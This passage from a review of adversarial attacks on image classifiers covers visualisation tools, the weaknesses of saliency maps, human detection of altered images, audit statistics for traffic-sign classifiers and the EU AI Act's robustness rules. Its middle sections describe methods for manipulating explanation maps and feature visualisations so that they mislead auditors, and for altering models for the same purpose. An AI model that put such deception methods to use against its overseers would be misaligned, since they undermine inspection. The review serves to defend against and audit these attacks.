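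The study had no comparison group, so it does not establish that the graphics produced the improvement. You and colleagues argue that no existing tool was similar enough for a fair comparison, and that AdvEx is meant to supplement ordinary teaching. But they could have given another group a short article to read for the same length of time. AdvEx itself contains written explanations, and its tutorial explains what an adversarial attack is, so some participants may have learned mostly by reading. The second quiz also came immediately after the session, so the study did not measure how much participants remembered a month later.

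In a questionnaire, participants gave AdvEx a median score of six out of seven for learning, engagement and enjoyment, and the median answer was that using it was not stressful. One participant was less engaged than the others and wanted to write code. These ratings are weaker evidence than the quiz results, because participants may be polite when a tool's makers ask them about it.

You and colleagues also interviewed seven experts on adversarial attacks, six of whom had taught the subject. Before the interviews, the experts worked through a list of tasks in AdvEx, examining two attacks on four networks and saying aloud what they were thinking. They had up to half an hour for each attack. All seven were positive about the tool. One said it could show learners that deeper networks are not necessarily more robust. Two noticed that the scatter plot of a robust network barely changed during an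 attack.

The experts also found that, after an attack, AdvEx does not clearly distinguish pictures the network had already mislabelled from those it mislabelled because of the attack. A developer using the tool could therefore mistake ordinary errors for successful attacks. Some experts wanted to compare the same network at two attack strengths side by side.

Two of the seven experts had taken part in earlier interviews about what the tool should do, so they were not entirely independent judges. The researchers collected the experts' opinions but did not score whether their conclusions about the networks were correct. *AdvEx* (You, 2023), a thesis on the same tool, claims that the tool also benefits experienced practitioners who need to inspect their models. The interviews suggest that this is possible, but testing it directly would require asking practitioners to find a known weakness and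 measuring how many succeed.

### Uses beyond teaching

The evidence from users of the other tools is much thinner.

| Tool | Pictures used | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-Playground (2017) | Handwritten digits | None reported |
| AEVis (2018 and 2020) | General photographs | Two experts in 2018, one of them again in 2020 |
| Activation atlas (2019) | General photographs | None reported |
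| Massif (2020) | General photographs | Invented user; study planned |
| Bluff (2020) | General photographs | Informal positive feedback; studies planned |
| AdvEx (2023) | Small colour pictures | 12 learners and seven experts |
| AdvAttackVis (2024) | Handwritten digits | None reported |

AEVis comes closest to a test with developers. Its two experts belonged to a team that had won competitions in attacking image classifiers, and they wanted to understand errors to design better attacks and defences. One said that AEVis helped him find the causes of errors "quickly and effectively". But both had also helped set the tool's requirements, and nobody measured how long the same work would have taken without it.

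The Massif team planned a more useful test, in which students would use the tool to choose units to delete from a network and the researchers would measure how much the attack success rate fell. Their later paper on Bluff still listed deleting units as future work. Such a test would also have to measure accuracy on ordinary pictures, since the network may need a unit that an attack exploits. It should also include a new attack designed for the edited network, because an attacker may switch to another route if one is blocked.

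None of these studies included an auditor. Auditors would need access to a network's internal values to trace its units, but the makers of commercial sign readers keep their software secret. An atlas can also change with the choice of layout method or grid size. Carter and colleagues call atlases "inadequate" for helping researchers improve their models, partly because it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. An auditor therefore could not rely on atlases made before and after an update to show that it had fixed a problem.

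OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* presents a better understanding of a network's internal decisions as a way to find its weaknesses and investigate its failures. The whale example supports using an atlas to decide what to test, but the auditor would then need robustness-testing software to measure how often the error occurs.

Recent studies of more general tools include user tests that would also be useful here. *VITAL* (2025) surveys people to test whether feature visualisations help them predict how covering part of a picture will change a unit's response. Massif, Bluff and activation atlases depend on people interpreting such images correctly. If a unit that looks like a "scales" detector responds to something else, the user's explanation of the attack will be wrong.

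*NeuroViz* (2026) compares a tool for understanding how networks learn with six others. The AdvEx study made no such comparison. In *ChannelExplorer* (2025), nine graduate students used a tool for exploring a general photograph classifier in one-hour sessions, each led by one of the tool's makers. According to the paper, using the tool effectively requires a deep understanding of neural networks. None of these three studies tested whether users could find or fix a vulnerability to attack in a driving, surveillance or moderation model.

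None of the studies of the seven attack tools and atlases reports that a user made a deployed classifier more robust. Researchers could test whether a visualisation tool helps developers do this by giving two groups the same vulnerable model and the same amount of time, but giving only one group the tool. They could then attack both repaired models with an attack that neither group had seen.

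## Whether visual explanations and human viewers detect an attack

Most tools for studying attacks use either saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's output, or feature visualisation. AdvAttackVis draws saliency maps, while Massif, Bluff and activation atlases use feature visualisation.

### What the pictures measure

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient of a label's score S at each pixel:

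E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

The gradient map shows pixels with large gradients as bright. For a linear classifier, the gradient at each pixel is that pixel's weight, so every picture gets the same map. For a neural network, the map varies from picture to picture.

A gradient measures sensitivity to a tiny change, which is not quite the same as importance. If a network's score for "stop sign" is already near its maximum, slightly changing a pixel in the middle of the sign may hardly affect it. Integrated gradients addresses this by combining the gradients of a series of pictures between a blank one and the real one. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working back through the network, and Grad-CAM uses a late layer to highlight a whole region.

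Other methods cover parts of the picture and record how much the classifier's score changes. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) argues that such explicit edits make an explanation testable. These methods need only the score, so an outsider can use them without seeing the weights.

Feature visualisation shows what a unit in the network responds to, but not why the network classified a particular picture as it did. Software starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the unit's response. The result approximates the input that produces the strongest response, so a visualisation that looks like feathers does not show how strongly the same unit responds to an ordinary photograph of a car.

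### Maps that barely change when the weights are random

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a saliency map that explains what a trained network learned should change when that network's weights are randomised. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using the photograph classifier Inception v3 and small networks that labelled images of digits or clothes. They randomised the layers one by one, starting nearest the output, and compared the maps from before and after.

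The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the network's layers were randomized, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when every layer was random. With integrated gradients, the division of pixels into positive and negative influences broke down almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization. Someone comparing the maps by eye could have concluded that the trained and randomized networks both relied on the bird.

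The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks memorised with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but they did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. An edge detector, which finds sharp changes in brightness without a neural network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. A map that traces a stop sign may therefore show only where the sign's edges are.

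Later researchers disputed how much the test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agrees with Adebayo and colleagues that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomisation. The test has since become common. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to the type of model that finds signs and people, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check a new kind of map. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

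### Changing the explanation but not the label

An attacker can also target the saliency map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imperceptibly altered 512 photographs that the network SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. Every label stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed, but the maps changed greatly. In one example, the network still labelled a picture "trailer truck", but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. Of the three mapping methods they attacked on these photographs, integrated gradients was the most resistant.

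Even when the researchers added random noise, moving each pixel up or down by eight of the 255 brightness steps, fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. That figure exaggerates what a viewer would notice, because the overall shape of the maps changed little. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports that noise also changed explanations of handwritten digits, sometimes dramatically, including explanations made by covering parts of the picture.

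Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered images so that their explanation maps resembled ones they had chosen. They gave a photograph of a dog the map for a photograph of a cat, and made another map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six explanation methods on the VGG-16 network, using 100 images for each method. No label changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

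Their explanation is geometric. All the pictures that receive the same score form a surface, and the gradient points at right angles to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score unchanged but turns the gradient a long way. The change in a gradient map is at most

|λ| × d,

where λ is the sharpest bend nearby and d is the distance travelled along the surface. Ordinary networks consist of nearly flat pieces joined at kinks, where the bend is extreme. Smoothing out the kinks when computing the map recovered the original explanations, and the smoothed maps were also much harder to attack directly.

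Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the map can still be correct in such cases. It shows which pixels the network is sensitive to, and altering the picture changes which pixels those are. This supports the mathematics of the method but is little help to a user who wants to know why the software classified the picture as a truck.

The weakness also affects newer models based on CLIP, which links pictures to text. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) demonstrates targeted changes to these models' explanation maps that leave their predictions the same.

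A map can also fail to reveal an ordinary attack on the label. Grad-CAM's highlighted region moved to an earlier type of adversarial patch, but it did not move to the faint patches in *IAP* (2025), even though they caused the error. A normal-looking map is therefore not evidence that a picture is free of tampering, though a map that highlights a strange corner is still a good reason to investigate.

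### Models altered to mislead an auditor

The attacks described so far change only the image, but a developer can also change the model. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows mathematically that someone who controls a model can make its explanations show almost anything.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) modified Inception-V1 so that the feature visualisations of units in its last layer showed images of their choice, including the Mona Lisa. When they changed the visualisations of the whole layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In ResNet-50, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, with no change in accuracy.

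They then examined an Inception-V1 network that nobody had tampered with. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two-thirds of the network's layers, the visualisations resembled photographs of the same class about as little as photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered only the final-layer units of this one network.

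Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong additional knowledge of the network, the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses cannot guarantee a useful prediction about its response to any other image. Two units can share both of these images, and so have identical visualisations, even if one responds strongly to every photograph of a car and the other to none. This is a worst-case result, so a particular visualisation may still be informative.

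An auditor who sees only pictures supplied by the developer therefore cannot tell from them whether the developer picked the most reassuring of several maps, altered the photographs slightly, or modified the model. An honest developer could also mislead the auditor by using a method whose maps look sensible whatever the network has learned. None of these studies reports a real case of deception, and Geirhos and colleagues say they do not know whether one is likely. But they conclude that feature visualisations are not a reliable auditing tool for anyone who did not train the model.

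An auditor with direct access to the model could avoid some of these problems by choosing the photographs, computing the maps independently and running the randomisation test. An auditor who can only submit pictures could still cover the highlighted region and check whether the score falls. Comparing several explanation methods also helps. Dombrowski and colleagues altered each picture to mislead one method at a time, so another method might have given a conflicting map. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than a conflict, because many methods rely on the same gradients and can fail together.

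Even with access to the network, an inspector may miss a manipulated visualisation. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) note that an inspector could easily spot the extra components that some earlier manipulations added to a network. Their own method leaves the network's design unchanged. It worked almost perfectly on small networks and partly on larger ones. In ResNet-50, the false visualisation showed a Dalmatian's eyes and fur but not the whole target picture. They also propose a way to recover what a manipulated unit really responds to. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside real photographs. Those photographs can also mislead, because a developer can manipulate which of them excite a unit most.

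### Explanations that resist manipulation

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) offers mathematical guarantees for individual pixels. The method makes many noisy copies of a picture, draws a map for each, and measures the share of maps in which each pixel ranks among the most important. It certifies a pixel as important if this share exceeds a threshold τ, certifies consistently low-ranking pixels as unimportant, and gives no verdict on the rest. With high confidence, the verdict holds for any change to the picture below a limit. The formula for this limit is the same as in DualShield's guarantee for image matching, with τ in place of the share of matching comparisons. Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but makes the classifier less accurate.

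They compared 12 explanation methods on five photograph classifiers. LRP, which traces a score back through the layers, and RISE, which covers random parts of the picture, had the best balance of stability, accurate location and faithfulness to the model. Dombrowski and colleagues had manipulated LRP and other methods in 2019, so the protection comes from the averaging, not from LRP itself. The guarantee covers small changes to the picture, but not changes a developer has made to the model, and it does not ensure that stable pixels are relevant.

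In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) present a variant of Grad-CAM designed to resist manipulation by models trained to produce misleading maps. They report that it matches standard Grad-CAM on models without such training. It also passed a test of its resistance, but they built that test themselves, so attacks by other researchers would provide stronger evidence.

A developer can instead train a network to produce steadier saliency maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. People in its user study found the resulting explanations more sufficient and trustworthy, but Adebayo and colleagues had already shown that convincing maps can be uninformative. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a model with stable explanations may still use the wrong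 features, and tries to train for both stable explanations and the right features.

These methods are still mostly research proposals. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls the literature on certified explanations "still emergent". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) offers a checklist of what to report with the maps already in common use.

### Guessing the machine's answer

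People might notice an attack that a visual explanation does not reveal. Zhou and Firestone recruited 1,800 people online for the eight experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). In seven, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures and asked them to match each answer to its picture. In the other, they asked what each picture showed. Some pictures were abstract patterns that a network had labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel". Others were altered digits, photographs with a small patch in the corner, or computer-generated objects with misleading textures.

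Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed their data and calculated how often participants agreed with the machine on average.

| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
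| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same, asked only "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
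| Computer-generated objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In the experiments with 48 labels, no participant agreed with the classifier on even half the pictures. Participants needed only two matches out of 48 to count as above chance, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45 per cent of blindfolded people would have met that threshold.

They also ran new experiments in which people chose one of four labels for patterns that had fooled a network. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also suit an orange curve. With alternatives like these, people chose the machine's label for ten such patterns 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. With randomly chosen alternatives, the figure was 49.8 per cent. People seem to have eliminated labels that did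 not fit the colour or shape.

This criticism does not overturn Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can guess the machine's label better than chance, but the ability is weak and depends on which labels they are offered. The patch result is the most relevant to security, but participants in that experiment knew that the machine had made a mistake and had only two labels to choose from. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could guess the label produced by a faint change spread across a whole photograph.

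### Faint changes and human choices

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested such faint changes on people. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered to push networks towards a different label, and had unlimited time to respond. For example, they might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. They chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance.

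When pictures were altered by at most two brightness steps, people followed the direction of the alteration in 52 per cent of trials. A neural network that had not been used to make the changes did so in 85.3 per cent. Nearly 400 people took part in each of the three main experiments, so the two-point difference from an even split is unlikely to be chance. People also chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed, which rules out a simple preference for the clearer picture.

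*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that different networks produced for one picture, and people could recognise features in the result. This suggests why people might respond to perturbations. It also fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations carry real information about the classes, though some of that information may be more recognisable to people than their account suggests.

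The alterations slightly bias viewers' judgements rather than making them mistake what a picture shows. Participants made relatively few errors when they labelled single altered pictures, even with changes of up to 16 steps. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) conjectures that adversarial examples for people do not exist, in the sense that no tiny change will make someone see a banana as a crocodile, and these experiments do not contradict that.

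### A reviewer behind the classifier

A reviewer who looks at a picture properly should be able to correct most wrong labels that faint perturbations cause, but people may be very bad at recognising that someone caused the error on purpose. The *IAP* researchers showed pairs of pictures to 28 people with a background in machine learning and asked which picture, if either, was adversarial. The participants identified the altered picture in 94.5 per cent of pairs with one type of patch, but in only 4.2 per cent with the fainter type. They could also compare it with the original, which a moderator checking an upload would normally lack. A reviewer may therefore restore a wrongly blocked photograph and record an ordinary classifier error, leaving the platform unaware that someone is probing its filter.

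Time pressure could make people worse even at correcting labels. In another experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues briefly showed 38 people pictures altered by up to 32 brightness steps. People made errors about four to nine percentage points more often than when the same perturbation was turned upside down. With unlimited time, people asked to tell cats from dogs still made more errors on the adversarial pictures, 13.5 per cent against 8.9 per cent, perhaps because such large changes hid useful details. Brief exposures in a laboratory are a poor guide to a moderator's shift, which may allow a few seconds for each picture but includes many pictures.

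None of these experiments measured the effects of workload, fatigue, or seeing the classifier's label before forming an opinion. Attacks were common in the experiments but may be rare in practice. If one picture in 1,000 is adversarial and a reviewer wrongly suspects 1 per cent of the others, they will raise about ten false alarms for every attack, and may soon stop looking for attacks. It is also unknown whether a saliency map beside the picture would help a reviewer find an attack, or whether a manipulated map would lead the reviewer to accept a wrong label.

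## Audits, standards and conformity tests

An auditor has to decide whether a classifier is good enough for its purpose, which takes more than showing that an attack can fool it. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (2022), by the TÜV group of German inspection companies, Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI, explains that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. The verdict therefore depends on which attacks and conditions the auditor picks.

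### Choices to make before testing

The auditor first has to specify what the attacker can do. In the PDQ tests, for example, increasing the number of attempts per picture from a few thousand to several million raised the share of missed pictures from 1 to 73 per cent. An auditor who leaves out the number of attempts could truthfully report either figure.

An audit should test the kinds of image changes that attackers are likely to make. Spammers on Chinese social media blurred, rotated and partly covered their pictures, so an audit of an upload filter that tests only invisible perturbations would miss these known tactics. For a car's traffic-sign classifier, stickers and tape on the sign are more relevant than edited pixels, unless the attacker can break into the car's computers.

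Operating conditions include distance, speed, light, weather and the type of camera. The auditor should set these before testing, because anyone who chooses them after seeing the results can make a system look better or worse.

An acceptable failure rate is harder to set for attacks than for ordinary errors, because attackers decide how often and where to attack, and the frequency of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. A car that missed 1 per cent of ordinary stop signs would make frequent mistakes, since drivers pass them every day. The harm from the same failure rate on signs with adversarial stickers would depend on how many signs attackers altered and where, and might be very small if such stickers were rare.

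An auditor must choose whether to test the classifier alone or the whole product. Testing the classifier is cheaper and can include white-box attacks, so it is a good way to find weaknesses. It cannot establish whether a car is vulnerable, because most of the attacks that worked on research models failed on production vehicles.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

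(1 − p)^n.

If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An auditor who sees none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, unless there are very few trials.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
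|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Wang and colleagues tested each combination three times. A car that recognised the sign in all three runs could still miss it on well over half of all approaches. Hundreds of runs per combination would take too long with a real car, which is one reason to do most testing on stored pictures.

Auditors who test on stored images can easily overstate the number of independent trials. Three hundred frames from one drive past one sign share the same light, camera and sticker, so they are closer to one trial than to 300. Dividing the trials among conditions also weakens the result for each condition. If an auditor runs 30 trials in each of ten kinds of weather and sees no failures, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent for the whole mixture but 9.5 per cent for fog alone.

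The calculation also covers only the attacks in the test. Suppose 1 per cent of all possible sticker designs fool a certain car. An auditor who tries 300 designs at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding none that work. An attacker who tests 300 random designs on the same model has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and could then use it repeatedly. The car's failure rate on the road could therefore be high even though few designs fool it.

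### An audit of a sign classifier

BSI worked with the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT to find out how AI in cars might be audited. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff et al., 2023) describes 50 requirements based on existing standards for road vehicles, and a trial of three of them on a traffic-sign classifier.

The researchers considered ten functions of a car, including lane keeping and collision avoidance. They chose the sign reader because it was cheap to build and easy to test, although they rated its importance for safety as low. They trained the classifier themselves, using a common type of network and 43 classes of German sign, so the trial tested the audit method rather than a product.

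| Requirement | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90% correct in the worst case | Simulated heavy rain | About 79% | Fail |
| Same | Computed attack on the digital pictures | About 21% | Fail |
| Training and test pictures are independent | Review of documents, code and data | Separate sets | Pass |
| Explanations match the intended design | Saliency maps for 60 pictures per class | Centre of the picture matters most | Pass |

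The rain test used 2,580 pictures, which gives a margin of error of less than two percentage points, so chance does not explain the failure. But the 90 per cent pass mark was only an example. Alagarswamy and colleagues say that experts would have to justify the figure for a real car and check whether the simulated rain resembled real rain. The team had trained the network without artificially varied pictures, which probably made it more sensitive to rain than a commercial sign reader would be.

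The 21 per cent is harder to interpret. The paper gives a numerical limit for the change to each picture but does not say how the team measured that change, so another auditor could not tell whether a rival system had faced an equally strong attack. The attack was also purely digital, and Alagarswamy and colleagues consider physical attacks a larger threat and testing against them more important.

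The explanation test has a more basic weakness. Another program crops each picture around the sign before the classifier receives it, so the sign is normally in the centre. A map that highlights the centre does not show whether the network uses the number on the sign or some meaningless texture near that number. The network that passed this check mislabelled about four in five pictures under attack, so even a plausible map that nobody has manipulated cannot replace an attack test.

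BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes the project as a first step towards a Technical Guideline. A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, set out to develop concrete test criteria, according to B2B Cyber Security. Alagarswamy and colleagues also wanted later audits to use real hardware and systems already in operation.

### When the auditor's attack is too weak

An auditor can also pass a vulnerable system because the attack used in the test does not work properly. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined how easily a security analyst could reproduce a published attack on traffic-sign classifiers. They chose GRAPHITE, which they considered the most advanced attack with usable documentation and code.

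The GRAPHITE attack had a published success rate of 77.5 per cent, measured over many simulated views of each altered sign. Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version, which achieved 75.4 per cent under the same conditions. When they used a different set of simulated views, the rate fell to 55.0 per cent. They suspected that the attack had adapted to the views its designers used.

In another digital experiment, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time without further changes. A change of perspective alone reduced this to 23 per cent, and combinations of five changes reduced it to between 7 and 18 per cent. The results also varied widely with the type of sign and the false label the attack was meant to produce.

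Hamon and Junklewitz then put printed patches on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Slightly changing the camera's angle could make the attack succeed or fail, while changes in lighting mattered less. They ran this test informally and did not give a success rate. They concluded that such attacks would be difficult on real roads without considerable money and knowledge, and that this should lower estimates of the threat.

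Their conclusion is reasonable for an attacker with limited time but less reassuring for an auditor. If two specialists could not get a published attack to work reliably, an audit team might also fail and mistake its own failure for the strength of the product. The auditor should therefore first show that the attack works on a model known to be vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues did before they tested production cars. AI coding assistants have probably made it easier to rebuild an attack than it was in 2023.

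The choice of model for such a check also matters. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner, 2024) found that the standard research models for traffic signs were much easier to fool than more general networks. An attack that succeeds on a standard model works, but it may be too weak to test a model that is harder to fool.

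In surveillance and content moderation, the Roseville police's count of false alerts and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's test of PhotoDNA come close to audits of deployed products. Both covered ordinary errors, so neither shows how the product would perform under attack.

### Software for robustness tests

Auditors can test a model with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free library of published attacks and defences, instead of writing every attack themselves. Hamon and Junklewitz recommend such libraries because they make tests more uniform and more accessible to people who do not specialise in machine learning. They also mention RobustBench, which compares models under common test conditions.

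NIST's Dioptra is a test platform on which users combine models, data, attacks and defences. It records each experiment, including the settings, so that others can repeat it. Such a record would help with the distance measure missing from the German audit.

The project by BSI and ZF produced its own toolbox, which includes simulated rain. Developers can therefore test against bad weather and deliberate attacks in the same program, and see whether a change that improves results on one worsens results on the other.

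Users of this software still have to decide which attackers are realistic and what failure rate is acceptable. The libraries contain only published attacks, and the default settings may be too weak for a particular model. Digital tests also omit the effects of printing, road conditions and cameras. A clean report therefore shows only that the attacks tried, at the settings used, failed on the images tested.

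### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Their security measures must address adversarial examples where appropriate. The article defines these as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is broad enough to include patches and cropped pictures as well as invisible changes.

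The article deals with ordinary errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. One requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and would cover errors caused by heavy rain. Another requires resilience to people who try to exploit a system's weaknesses, and would cover a computed attack. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research, so that standards and benchmarks can use both.

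Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to state an attack success rate. A buyer could therefore learn that a face-recognition system is 99 per cent accurate without learning how it performs against someone who tries to fool it.

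These duties are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The deadline for Annex III had been 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and of national arrangements for checking compliance.

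A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Auditors therefore have no harmonised standard for testing a classifier against adversarial inputs.

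To fill the gap, *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) matches the Act's duties to available checks on data, models, processes and finished products, and applies the scheme to a system under development in the car industry. Auditors can use such a scheme to decide which evidence to collect, but it does not have the legal effect of a harmonised standard.

### Cars, police cameras and platforms

Article 15 will not apply directly to cars, even after the date in 2028. Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists the EU's safety rules for motor vehicles. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few provisions of the Act apply to AI in Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

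An authority must grant a car model type approval before the manufacturer can sell it in the EU, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. UN Regulation 155 makes the manufacturer's management of cybersecurity risks part of this process. Alagarswamy and colleagues found that the regulation did not address AI's special weaknesses, and slides by BSI (2023) describe the important car regulations as largely lacking AI-specific features. BSI staff contributed to both, so the two assessments are not independent. A manufacturer could still include altered road signs in its risk analysis, but the regulation sets no pass mark for handling them.

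UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Herde lists it among recent rules and says that in 2025 a UN working group was developing another regulation for automated driving. The response to a false stop sign matters more in automated vehicles, because there may be no driver ready to correct it.

The amended AI Act also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that the provider intends only for assistance or convenience. If future vehicle rules adopt this definition, a sign reader that only displays the speed limit might be exempt from requirements that would apply to one that controls the car's speed. This distinction would reflect which system directly controls the car, but drivers can also act on a wrong number on the dashboard.

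Alagarswamy and colleagues described the draft of ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI and safety in road vehicles, as defining risk factors for weaknesses in AI behaviour. The International Organization for Standardization published the specification in December 2024. It is industry guidance and has no legal force of its own.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary for everyone, including police and platforms. It covers adversarial inputs under the term "evasion attacks" and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. An auditor could use these categories to describe a test precisely, but the taxonomy doesn't set an acceptable failure rate.

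The AI Act has no general exemption for police use, though it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The law firm Arthur Cox lists law enforcement and biometrics among the areas in Annex III. Remote facial identification systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and the Act separately restricts police from using them in real time in public places.

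It is less clear whether licence-plate readers are high-risk. A plate is not a physical feature of a person, so reading one is not biometric identification. A reader could still be high-risk if the police use it for one of the law-enforcement tasks listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help with such questions but are still a draft for consultation. These rules do not protect American drivers from errors in American camera networks.

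Annex III of the EU AI Act does not list content moderation, so an upload filter is not high-risk merely because a platform uses it to remove pictures. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must also pay for independent audits every year. An error rate on ordinary uploads would not show how many disguised pictures get past the filter.

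### Fixed tests and new attacks

The law sets no threshold for attacks, so regulators could ask every manufacturer to run the same published test. The main argument for doing so is that the results would be comparable. In Hamon and Junklewitz's experiment, a change in test conditions alone caused the fall from 75.4 to 55.0 per cent, so if two companies choose their own conditions, their results are little help in judging which product is safer. A fixed test also lets an auditor check whether a software update has made a product worse, and gives small manufacturers a clear target.

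The main argument against a fixed test is that developers can train for it. A product trained on one patch, like Wei and colleagues' person detector, would pass a test based on that patch but might fail against a new one.

Fixed tests can also keep unrepresentative models and attacks in use. Pavlitska and colleagues criticise research on traffic signs for reusing the same few models and the same black and white patches. If certification depended on such a test, companies would have more reason to spend money on defending against those patches than on looking for other weaknesses.

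An audit could run the same public tests on every product under the same conditions, then add attacks that the developer had not seen, including some designed for that product. The public tests would allow comparisons between products, and the hidden attacks would make training for the test less useful. The auditor would have to replace the hidden attacks regularly, because developers learn something about them each time a product fails.

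Testing with hidden attacks would cost more, and results would not be strictly comparable between products that faced different attacks. The auditor could make them more comparable by publishing the attacker's assumed knowledge, the number of attempts and the kinds of change allowed, while keeping the attack patterns secret. A certificate should also name the software version and expire after a major update or a relevant new attack, since a car or camera may stay in use for years after its test.

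## Public demonstrations and the responses to them

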